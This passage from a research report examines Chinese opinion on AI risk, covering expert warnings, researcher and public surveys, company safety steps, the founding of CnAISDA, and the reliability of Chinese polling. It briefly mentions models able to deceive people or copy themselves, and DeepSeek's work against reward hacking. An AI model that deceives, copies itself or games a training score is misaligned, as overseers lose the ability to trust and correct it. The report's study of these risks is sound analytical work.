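People in both countries warned about AGI and about systems that escape human control, and people in both were interested in international cooperation. Both also discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote in a paper that the default result of such an explosion would inevitably be catastrophic. In its 2024 requirements for generative AI, TC260 told companies to be cautious with any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The clearest difference was that only the Chinese documents treated politically forbidden content as a safety problem.

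These findings refute the claim that nobody in China talks about such dangers, but they can't show how many people do, because Wasil and Durgin left out everyone who disagreed or had said nothing. Suppose 50 of 100 senior experts in one country have warned of catastrophe, and 50 of 1,000 in another. A search for striking quotations would produce much the same collection for both. Wasil and Durgin call the Chinese scholars who fear existential risk an "influential minority", which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They acknowledge most of these limits and describe their method as subjective.

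The evidence for American views relies heavily on senators and congressional witnesses, while much of the evidence for Chinese views comes from academic writing and official documents. Yoshua Bengio, who is counted on the American side, works in Montreal.

### What surveys of researchers can tell

A survey could show how common each view is among researchers in China if it reached enough of them and reported their answers separately. The largest recent survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), did neither. The University College London team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint website between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran for a month in the summer of 2024, in English only.

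The survey's reported response rate of 7.6 percent matches the 7,595 people who started it. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3 percent of those invited, finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 of them. Of the 3,765 who named the country they work in, 8 percent, or about 300 people, named China. The published results don't show their answers separately.

About 3 percent of all respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, while 11 percent named malicious use, the most common answer. The 3 percent should not be quoted as a Chinese figure, because researchers in China may have answered differently from the rest. If they answered at the same rate, only about ten of them named existential risk. Asking only for the greatest worry also misses some concern about extinction, since a person who thinks it possible may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. 51 percent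 of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, so most did not dismiss advanced AI as a fantasy.

Even separate results for the 300 would be a poor guide to opinion in China. They had all posted papers in English and were willing to fill in an English questionnaire without payment. The survey left out engineers at companies that publish nothing, who may know the most about the strongest models. Chinese researchers who work in California count as American in these figures. The answers also predate DeepSeek's rise in early 2025 and the incidents of 2026, and opinions may have changed since.

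O'Donovan and colleagues review four other surveys of AI researchers and experts, each with 475 to 2,778 respondents, but cite no results for China from any of them. None of the five surveys is representative of Chinese researchers. Pollsters have surveyed Chinese students, but students are not yet building frontier models.

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, counted papers on the safety of frontier models with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. The average rose from six a month to nearly 15 between 2023 and the spring of 2024. Eleven research groups, mostly at universities, produced a large share of the papers. The count shows that more Chinese scientists were working on safety, but it is only a rough measure of interest in superintelligence, because safety research also includes problems such as how to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests.

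### What companies say and do

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, an American institution, spoke with people at Chinese laboratories when he visited the 2026 Shanghai conference. He reports that they define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike being, and that they see it as one of several long-term goals. DeepSeek, for example, is adding images and other media to its models because it considers this necessary for AGI. Someone who defines AGI this way could expect it soon and have no opinion about superintelligence. Graylin doesn't name his sources, so his account is a general impression and may not fit every company.

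He also found that laboratories generally treat safety as a duty to the regulator and already find the rules a burden. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people told him that American limits on chip sales make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power have less of it for testing. This argument serves their interests, since they want the chips, but it also implies that safety tests are among the things they cut when resources are tight.

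Many of these companies have formally promised to do more. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries pledged to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds for taking protective action. The Chinese company Zhipu signed then, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined in February 2025. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry organised the domestic pledge of December 2024, whose 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues see it as a Chinese version of the Seoul commitments and a sign that foreign ideas about safety can gain acceptance in China. However, Graylin heard little about loss of control in July 2026, which suggests that any such acceptance was still limited.

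Companies have acted more firmly on hacking. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time to test the model with vetted security partners and strengthen its controls. The delay is better evidence of concern than a signature because it put Z.ai at a disadvantage in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks.

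But a delay is only temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts the delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of such attacks.

Other companies have taken smaller steps, some of which have little to do with dangerous AI. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) reports that the department ranks alongside ByteDance's main model team, but almost all the work it lists concerns data, such as finding it, cleaning it and checking its quality. DeepSeek has worked on a problem closer to loss of control, according to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. It tries to reduce "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the intended task. Yet Concordia AI concluded from its own tests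 of frontier models in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

This pattern makes commercial sense. A hacking tool can embarrass its maker within days, and customers and regulators can see the damage. Spending money to prevent a superintelligence from escaping brings a company no comparable return, and its competitors benefit just as much.

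### How experts created CnAISDA

The founding of CnAISDA is the best-documented case of Chinese scientists turning their worries about AI into an institution. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety, and some Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at a BAAI conference in June 2024. A month later the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai began to compete for the role. Singer and colleagues found that websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute appeared before any official one existed. In September 2024 Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations with a name very close to the one CnAISDA later took.

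CnAISDA launched in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now works at Tsinghua, wrote about the launch in a Hong Kong newspaper on 12 February. MIRI's memo wrongly dates the launch to June 2025, probably because Singer and colleagues published their history, which MIRI cites, that month.

The founders managed to include their fears in the network's first public document, which mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The English version proposes setting "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose such risks, while the Chinese version proposes only early warning (预警) of them and doesn't mention thresholds. Setting a threshold would commit someone to stating in advance how much danger is too much, so the English version proposes a stronger commitment. The word order in the network's name also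 differs, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

The experts mainly won the right to speak for China abroad. CnAISDA brings together existing bodies such as BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and in mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and soon had more than 100 staff. Fu Ying said CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry had given it. They think the government backed the network largely because it wanted to take part in international talks. Sharing the role among many institutions also meant the government did not have to choose one.

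Singer and colleagues saw a possible sign of deeper influence in the Politburo's study session of April 2025. The official summary called for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", nearly the same list that Xi gave in Shanghai 15 months later. But similar wording can't show where an idea came from, and Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo that day, is not among the four founders that Singer and colleagues profile. If scientists did change the leaders' minds, they may have done it through private briefings rather than through CnAISDA.

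Power over companies would be a stronger sign of influence than taking part in foreign conferences. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable tester of frontier models in China, but in July 2026 he found little public evidence that it had legal authority to examine models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or any other developer before release.

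## What have surveys of the Chinese public and students found?

Pollsters have asked the Chinese public about AI more often than they have asked Chinese researchers. Most respondents expect AI to do more good than harm, and most want it regulated. Only a few polls include questions about human extinction or losing control of AI, and hardly any cover superintelligence.

The two most useful recent surveys date from the winter of 2025–26. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 2,036 adults in China in December 2025 as part of a seven-country study. They used the survey company Dynata's online panel, with quotas intended to match the population by age, gender and education. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in China online in January 2026. This nine-country study is mainly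 about military AI but also includes questions on the dangers of AI in general.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation by Stanford University's HAI institute, includes two larger international surveys. Ipsos polled 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. According to a footnote, Ipsos gave Stanford the Chinese data but may not have included them in its own published reports, which makes them hard to check. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. The index gives no Chinese sample size for either survey.

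Older polls focused more on extreme risk. In *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, recruiting them through online forums open only to current students and paying each a small sum. They also report results from a 2023 poll by the Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing group run by Zeng Yi, who has warned about superintelligence. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes a March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet. Nobody appears to have repeated any of these three polls.

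| Survey | Date | Respondents in China | Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungherr and colleagues | January 2026 | 1,000, online | Unchecked AI could threaten human survival (scale of 1 to 7) | Average 4.89 |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | December 2025 | 2,036 adults, online, with quotas | "AI requires regulation" (scale of 1 to 7) | Among the three highest averages in seven countries |
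| Ipsos | March–April 2025 | Adults, number not given | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85% agree |
| KPMG–Melbourne | Published 2025 | Employees, online, number not given | Willing to trust AI at work; intentionally use it there | 73%; 88% |
| Corvino and Li | April 2024 | 1,028 students at two elite universities | AI will do more good than harm; the government should regulate it | 80% agree; 85.3% agree |
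| The Paper | March 2024 | Over two-thirds under 35 | AI's continued development might lead to loss of control | 63% agree |
| Center for Long-term AI | 2023 | Number not given | Six-month pause on models beyond GPT-4; mandatory safety frameworks | 27.4% support; 90.8% support |

### Benefits, worries and jobs

Ipsos has the best record of how optimism about AI has changed. In its survey published in January 2022, 78 percent of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. The Chinese share was the highest in any country polled, and by 2025 it had risen by nine points, according to Stanford HAI's index. *China's Last Bus*, an Asterisk article citing the same index, puts it at more than 85 percent, against less than 45 percent of Americans. Optimism has grown in both countries, and the gap has hardly changed. Ipsos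 gave respondents in both countries the same statement, so the wording is unlikely to explain the gap, though translation could contribute to it.

However, the statement is about products and services, so someone who likes a translation app can agree with it and still dread what AI may become in 20 years. Ipsos also found that 78 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, compared with 56 percent worldwide. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products. Fewer than half of the Chinese respondents said such products made them nervous, but if the share was close to half, many of the excited respondents must also have been nervous.

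Support for AI is lower in polls that ask for more commitment. The public relations firm Edelman found that 54 percent of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17 percent in the United States, as reported in Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025). The Chinese figure is about 30 points below the Ipsos one, plausibly because people can find AI useful overall without wanting more of it.

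At work, Chinese employees use and trust AI more than Americans do. In the KPMG–Melbourne survey, 73 percent were willing to rely on its output and share information with it, and 88 percent used it intentionally, compared with about half of Americans on each question. Stanford HAI warns that such online surveys overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, but the differences between countries remained when the researchers adjusted for age and education. *AI Usage Among Chinese Workers Significantly Exceeds the Global Average*, from the payroll company ADP, reports lower use on a stricter question, with 73 percent of Chinese workers using AI several times a week.

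In one comparison, Chinese students were more worried about AI than American adults, the reverse of the usual picture. Corvino and Li asked their students how much they worried about AI's effects on their daily lives, using the wording of an American poll. About 49 percent of the students worried little or not at all, and 31 percent were worried. Among American adults, 72 percent worried little or not at all. The American poll was a year older and covered adults of every kind, so the comparison doesn't show that Chinese people in general worry more. Eighty percent of the students also expected AI to be good for society, so some of them held that view while worrying about how AI would affect their own lives.

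The evidence on jobs is just as mixed. According to press accounts of a University College London survey in 2026, fewer than 10 percent of Chinese respondents were worried about jobs. The accounts don't describe how the university drew its sample, so the figure is weak evidence. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether AI was likely to cause widespread unemployment, and Chinese answers averaged 4.67 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is the strongest agreement. Most workers in China interviewed for The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) also felt some anxiety, but they were not a representative sample.

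These results could all be right, because the same person may answer "Are you worried about your job?" and "Will AI cause mass unemployment?" differently. A programmer, for example, may expect AI to put many people out of work but assume that she will be among those who learn to use it. Ipsos found that people in China were more hopeful than most about AI's effect on both their own jobs and the job market.

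A smaller study, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), is often cited for the contrast between Chinese and European attitudes. In it, 60 people in China and 52 in Germany rated short descriptions of what AI might do in the next decade. The Chinese participants were more optimistic, but they gave risks and benefits about equal weight in their overall judgments, while the Germans gave benefits about twice the weight of risks. The samples were small and made up of people recruited because they were easy to reach, so the results are very weak evidence about attitudes in either country.

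### Support for regulation

Support for regulating AI is strong in China. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Average agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in India and South Africa. The Chinese public is unusually optimistic about AI but still wants it regulated, as do the much less optimistic publics in Britain and the United States.

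Students gave similar answers in Corvino and Li's survey, where 85.3 percent agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI and 6 percent disagreed. (The first figure comes from the article's main text. The summary at the top wrongly gives it as 31 percent.) In the 2023 poll by the Center for Long-term AI, 90.8 percent wanted a framework for ethics, safety and governance to be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Two of these three results concern what the government should do, and people in China may be careful what they tell pollsters about that.

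Optimism about AI and support for regulating it seem to conflict only if regulation means slowing AI down. Some people might also be optimistic because they assume the government has AI under control, but none of these surveys tests that explanation for China. Across the seven countries combined, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk and people who knew more about it were more likely to want regulation, while trust in government made no difference.

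Respondents can agree that AI needs rules without giving anything up, so Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features and researchers work out which features drove their choices. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation, was written by either government or technology firms, and was either national or international. A computer combined these features at random. If people chose the safety proposals more often than the innovation proposals, whatever the other features, they must have cared about safety for its own sake.

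Across all seven countries, respondents chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points. In China the result leaned the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese respondents had no preference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 7 times in 100. Any preference they have for safety over innovation is probably small, because they made roughly 18,000 choices, enough to reveal a strong preference. This doesn't mean that they don't care about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology.

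Chinese respondents preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms, as did those in Germany, Britain and the United States. Of the seven publics surveyed, only the Chinese public preferred national regulation to international regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and the other five favoured international rules. The study's abstract states that citizens prefer international approaches, which is true of the seven countries combined but not of China.

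The student survey seems at first to contradict this. Corvino and Li asked students to respond to the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61 percent disagreed and 26 percent agreed. (Here too the summary has a misprint, giving 7 percent instead of 60.7.) The finding has become standard evidence that educated young Chinese want to work with the United States, but the statement is a poor test of that. A student should also disagree with it if they think AI will be dangerous whatever governments do, or if they think cooperation is necessary but have no hope of it.

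Even if most of the students did want cooperation, the two results are compatible. Someone can want the Chinese government to write China's rules and still think those rules will fail unless the US government adopts similar ones. The samples also differ, since one consists of students at the country's two most prestigious universities and the other was built to resemble the adult population. A government considering a treaty should probably give more weight to the newer, broader survey, which suggests that an international regulator would start with less support in China than a set of matching national laws.

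### Extinction and loss of control

The most recent evidence on extreme risk comes from a survey that Ipsos ran in China for Jungherr and colleagues. When asked whether unchecked AI development could threaten human survival, respondents gave an average answer of 4.89 out of 7. That was higher than the average for mass unemployment, and higher than the 4.20 for whether growing use of AI in decisions could make people lose control over their lives. This suggests that the average Chinese respondent accepts that AI could be an existential threat, at least when a survey raises the possibility.

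An average of 4.89 doesn't show how opinions are spread. It could mean that nearly everyone picked 5 and mildly agrees, or that about 65 percent picked 7 and the rest picked 1, which would make the public sharply divided. The statement is also easy to agree with. It says that AI *could* threaten humanity, which a person might accept while putting the chance at one in a thousand. And it applies only to AI that nobody keeps in check, so respondents who trust the authorities to control AI can agree without worrying.

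This would fit what Concordia AI tentatively concluded from weaker polls in 2024, that the public seemed to think AI could cause human extinction but also thought the risks were controllable. In one of those polls, by The Paper, 63 percent agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. *The State of AI Safety in China* points out that it isn't clear what the pollsters or the respondents meant by "loss of control".

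The students were less alarmed, with only 17.3 percent worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race and 63.7 percent not worried. This doesn't necessarily mean that students and the wider public disagree, because Corvino and Li asked whether people were worried about the threat, while Jungherr and colleagues asked whether it was possible. Someone who thinks the threat is real but remote would count as unconcerned in the student survey and as agreeing in the other. The surveys were also nearly two years apart, and AI changed a great deal in between.

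Corvino and Li's best-known result is that students ranked AI last among five possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. The ranking doesn't show how likely students thought each cause was, since a student who was seriously afraid of all five would still have to put one last. American adults also put AI last when an American group asked them a nearly identical question in 2023.

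The same students put existential risk near the top when they ranked the risks of AI itself, although they had put AI last among possible causes of extinction. Surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-choice votes, at 26.6 percent, and existential risk came second, ahead of misinformation and inequality. When Corvino and Li also counted lower choices, existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation. Either ranking alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how much the students cared about extinction from AI.

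In the nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues studied, people who saw more danger in AI were more supportive of its military uses. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that some respondents may regard a dangerous technology as one their country needs. Even so, respondents in every country, including China, were least willing to accept a weapon that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Of all the results from China, this comes closest to showing that the public wants people to keep control over a specific kind of AI.

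### Pauses and superintelligence

Asking people whether they support a pause in AI development tests their concern better than a general question about risk, because a pause has obvious drawbacks. Among the students, 35 percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 43 percent opposed it. In the Center for Long-term AI's 2023 poll, 27.4 percent supported a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and 5.65 percent supported stopping all research on large models for six months. If these were alternative answers to one question, about a third of respondents wanted some kind of pause, close to the students' 35 percent.

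Both results date from before Chinese companies came close to the frontier. A pause on models beyond GPT-4 would have stopped American companies first and given Chinese ones time to catch up, so the low support for it is striking. The same pause today would stop Chinese companies too. There don't seem to be newer figures for China, and even large international polls sometimes leave the country out. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that the consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about the AI race and their trust in Chinese models, but the poll did not include China.

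Only two results concern superintelligence, and neither is directly about it. Half of the students Corvino and Li surveyed agreed that AI will one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third disagreed. Students at Tsinghua, who said they knew more about AI, were less likely to agree than students at Peking University. The question didn't define "more intelligent", so a student could agree because computers already beat people at chess and arithmetic, or because she expected a machine that could outwit every government.

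The Center for Long-term AI published a separate survey in 2023. It asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI" (强人工智能), which covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. About 76 percent thought people could achieve it, but most did not expect it before 2050. Corvino and Li add that around 90 percent expected it only after 2120. That is hard to reconcile with the milder statement about 2050, and one of the two reports may contain a mistake. Neither survey asked what respondents thought a superintelligence would do, or whether they wanted anyone to build one.

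## How far can opinion surveys in China be trusted?

Surveys in China are accurate enough to show what large majorities think, such as that AI is useful, but not to measure how many people fear superintelligence. For questions about AI, how pollsters find respondents and word their questions may matter more than respondents' fear of the authorities, which is the best-known reason to doubt Chinese surveys.

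### Who answers, and what they understand

Most recent surveys of the Chinese public use online panels, whose members usually answer questionnaires for money. According to *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025), these panels over-represent young, urban and educated people, and often Communist Party members too. Some panel members are nearly professional survey takers who rush through the questions, and some are bots. In the 2000s Chinese and Western universities often ran large face-to-face surveys together, but Truex says this has become harder over the past ten years.

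Researchers try to correct a skewed panel by giving extra weight to the groups it under-represents. This fails when a group is missing altogether, and Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs. Weighting can also fail in surveys about AI, because a retired farmer who fills in questionnaires on her phone is probably more comfortable with technology than her neighbours, and giving her answers extra weight doesn't show what they think.

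Even so, a skewed panel is unlikely to explain the optimism Ipsos found. Suppose the panel represents three-quarters of Chinese adults, and 85 percent of them see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. If only half of the remaining quarter agree, the national figure would still be 76 percent, far above the American one.

Translation causes errors that a larger sample can't reduce. *Anquan* is ambiguous, and so is the Chinese term for loss of control (失控), which also describes a skidding car or an outburst of temper. Someone who has never read about superintelligence may take a term for it, such as 超级智能, to mean only a very clever product. When pollsters compare countries, they can mistake these differences in wording for differences in opinion.

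Many respondents have probably never thought about superintelligence before a pollster mentions it. Truex reports that in Chinese surveys, women, older people, the less educated and people with rural household registration are more likely to answer "don't know" or give no answer to sensitive questions. If an online form has no "don't know" option, people without an opinion have to invent one or leave the survey. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Among the students Corvino and Li studied, those who knew more about AI had lower expectations of it, but in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who knew more were more likely to support regulation.

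### Agreement and the "standard" answer

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster shows them, which could explain a modest majority. When 63 percent of The Paper's respondents agreed that AI might lead to loss of control, 26 percent might have agreed with anything, with the other 74 percent evenly split. Automatic agreement is a poor explanation for the 85 percent who told Ipsos that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, because 70 percent of respondents would have to be agreeing automatically if the rest were evenly split. Corvino and Li's students clearly weren't agreeing automatically, since most of them rejected the statement about safe AI without US-China cooperation.

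Some respondents also treat a survey as an exam. Truex quotes the economist Yasheng Huang, who has run many surveys in China and warns that people sometimes try to guess the "standard" answer. On AI, this answer is easy to guess because officials promote the technology and also call for rules. Someone who knew only the official slogans would say that AI does more good than harm and needs regulation, which matches the poll results. But the slogans may also have persuaded people, and researchers can't distinguish sincere answers from guesses using a poll that measures only agreement.

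### How a list experiment works

Preference falsification means expressing a view, in public or to an interviewer, that differs from one's private view. A list experiment estimates how common it is without asking anyone to admit to it. Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang used one in 2018 to measure trust in the Chinese government.

The researchers randomly divided their respondents into groups. One group saw a list of four items (neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police) and reported how many they trusted, but not which ones. Another group saw the same list with "the central government" added. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if the second group reports a higher average count, the added item should be the reason. For example, if the first group trusted 2.10 items on average and the second 2.87 (both figures are invented), the difference of 0.77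 would mean that 77 percent trusted the central government. The researchers can't tell whether a person who answered "three" counted the government.

This protection disappears if someone trusts everything on the list or nothing on it, because the count then reveals their answer. The list includes drug users, whom few people trust, so that few respondents will trust everything on it. The method also assumes that the extra item doesn't change how people count the others. It works less well in person, where interviewers have seen respondents count the items on their fingers.

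This anonymity makes a list experiment much less precise than a direct question. Suppose that 2,000 people take part, 1,000 in each group, and that the number of items people choose has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is the square root of (1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045, which multiplied by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If all 2,000 people answered a direct question and split evenly, the margin would be about 2 points. The list experiment would need 32,000 people, 16 times as many, to match that.

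A list experiment can detect widespread concealment but is nearly useless for measuring rare opinions. If 10 percent of people secretly wanted China to stop building advanced AI, an experiment with 2,000 respondents could easily give an estimate anywhere from 1 to 19 percent.

### How much do Chinese respondents conceal?

One of the highest estimates comes from a 2024 study in *The China Quarterly* by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick. Truex cites it as evidence that surveys exaggerate support for the Party. The researchers ran online surveys in June and November 2020, each with a different sample of about 2,000 people and quotas for age, gender, income and province. Respondents first answered direct questions and then the same questions as list experiments.

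When asked directly in June, 94 percent said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, and 86 percent said China's system of government was best. The list experiments put support at 65 to 70 percent for Xi and just over 50 percent for the system. The article gives the average gap as 28.5 points in its introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion. Either figure is about double the 14-point average it reports for authoritarian countries.

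Carter and colleagues also asked about protest. Of the 64 percent who said they would not protest against the government, only 8 percent gave fear as the reason, or about 5 percent of all respondents. In the list experiment, nearly 40 percent of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. The article understates this gap because it compares the 40 percent with the 8 percent.

They think the true level of support may be lower still, because people may worry about online surveillance even in a list experiment. They see a sign of this in the lower support on questions that involved the leadership less directly. But people might like Xi more than they like the political system, and support ranked in the same order when people were asked directly.

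Other list experiments have found less concealment. Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares five studies, all of which still find majority support for the central government or its leaders. In the table, the gap is how far the list estimate falls below the direct answer.

| Study | How it reached people | What it measured | List estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang (2016) | In person, national sample | Trust in the central government | 88% | 4 points |
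| Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) | Online | Trust in national leaders | 62% | 28 points |
| Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) | Online | Confidence in the national government | 66% | About 25 points |
| Nicholson and Huang (2022) | Online | Trust in the central government | 77% | 14 points |
| Nicholson and Huang (2022) | Online | Trust in local government | 67% | 5 points |
| Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) | Online | Support for Xi Jinping | 65–70% | Nearly 30 points |

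The studies asked different questions in different years, which may explain part of the spread in their results. Tang had the best sample, but critics say his list included things other people could check, such as going to a sports match every week, so his respondents may have felt less anonymous. The later studies relied on online respondents. Truex is almost certain that surveys inflate support for the Party, but says nobody has yet combined a good national sample with a valid technique for sensitive questions.

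Nicholson and Huang also found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in government, while people with low incomes did not. If online panels overrepresent well-off city dwellers, they may also overrepresent people who conceal their views.

Other methods give more reason to think that many answers are honest. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020), by Truex and Xiaoxiao Shen, compares how often people skipped questions about the regime with how often they skipped political questions that were not sensitive. From the difference, it estimates that roughly 10 percent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing what they think of the regime. It also cites experiments in which people did not give more politically correct answers when told that a survey was affiliated with the Party. These experiments are only partly reassuring, because a respondent who assumes that the authorities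 can see every answer has no reason to change hers when a pollster names the Party.

### Is AI a sensitive subject?

The 28-point gap that Carter and colleagues found measures what people hide about Xi and the Party. It should not be subtracted from the Ipsos result on optimism about AI, because concealment depends heavily on the subject. Nicholson and Huang found a gap of 5 points for trust in local government and 23 points for support for the 2018 decision to remove the presidential term limit. In another list experiment, in Beijing, people were more candid about economic issues than about fundamental political ones.

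Most questions about AI risk seem closer to the economic end. The view that AI might escape human control is in line with Xi's speech in Shanghai, and people can predict mass unemployment without blaming anyone in particular. Corvino and Li's students most often ranked surveillance first among AI's risks, even though the Chinese state is an obvious example of that risk. They might have been thinking of companies, but they weren't avoiding the subject.

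Other AI questions are more political, such as whether the government can control a superintelligence, whether foreign inspectors should visit Chinese laboratories, or whether China should stop building frontier models. People have a reason to overstate their trust and patriotism when answering these. That might partly explain why Lundgren and Tallberg found that only Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation. But their respondents chose between packages that differed in several ways, so no single choice revealed much about a person's politics.

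Respondents are therefore more likely to conceal opposition to the government's plans for AI than fear of the technology itself. This is a bigger problem for a foreign government that wants to know whether the Chinese public would support a treaty than for one that wants to know whether people find AI dangerous.

### What the law allows foreigners to ask

China's Statistics Law, amended in September 2024, requires foreign organisations and individuals to get official approval before running a survey in China. The detailed rules are in the National Bureau of Statistics' *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004), which the bureau's licensing instructions cite as a basis for approving projects. The rules apply to any survey that a foreign organisation commissions, funds, takes part in or will receive the results of, so hiring a Chinese polling company doesn't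 avoid them.

A market survey, which concerns goods and commercial services, must go through a licensed agency. A social survey, which covers almost everything else, also needs approval for the project itself. The agency has to submit the questionnaire and research plan, and officials normally decide within 20 days. The agency can't change an approved project without permission. The law firm Pinsent Masons says officials carefully review the scope and content of each application. Officials must refuse surveys that would endanger national security or undermine social stability.

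Fines for breaking the rules are small, at 500 to 1,000 yuan for non-profit work and up to 30,000 yuan for commercial work. A polling company has more to lose than the fine, because a major offence disqualifies it from a licence for two years.

China also restricts foreign investment in survey work. The current nationwide rules, the *Special Administrative Measures (Negative List) for Foreign Investment Access (2024 Edition)*, took effect in November 2024. They ban foreign investment in social survey services and social science research institutes, and allow it in market surveys only through joint ventures (Beijing Municipal Government, English version, 2024). Looser rules can apply in pilot free-trade zones.

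These rules may affect what foreigners learn about Chinese opinion. A survey that asks whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks resembles market research, so it may not need project approval. Officials would first have to approve a survey that asks whether the government could control a superintelligence, so a cautious polling company might leave that question out.

The front page of an approved social survey must show the agency's licence number, the authority that approved the project and the approval number. Respondents can therefore see that officials have cleared the survey, which might make some cautious and reassure others that the questions are permitted.

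### Optimism as fear of being left behind

Even an honest survey answer can mislead if the question doesn't separate hope from fear. Zilan Qian argued in Asterisk in 2026 that many Chinese people embrace AI partly because they fear what will happen to them if they don't.

Qian traces this fear to the 1990s. By the end of 1999, market reforms had cost more than 24 million state-sector workers their jobs. In Tiexi, an industrial district in the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were out of work by the late 1990s. Workers like these had depended on their employers for housing, medical care and pensions as well as wages. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Many people concluded that those who had lost out were lazy or hadn't adapted. Official language encouraged this view by presenting the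 changes as inevitable.

The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses an opportunity will never get another. Qian sees the same fear in later rushes to learn English and computer programming, and in 2023, when more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. So a person who says AI has more benefits than drawbacks might mean AI is coming anyway and she can't risk missing it. Qian also cites a poll in which 95 percent of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49 percent believed it would replace jobs.

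This is a plausible account of how people can be both optimistic and anxious, but the evidence for it is mainly historical, and no survey has measured how common the motive is. Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real, especially among people whose lives improved with new technology. The fear may be weaker among people too young to remember the layoffs, although Qian believes it has spread across regions and classes.

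Surveys could get better evidence by asking people what they would want if others used AI less. Those who use it only to keep up should be relieved, while those who enjoy it would want to keep using it. The closest existing result is that more of the students opposed a worldwide pause on large AI systems than supported one. Such a pause would not leave China behind, so their opposition counts somewhat against Qian's explanation. But some of the students may have opposed it because they hoped for careers in AI.

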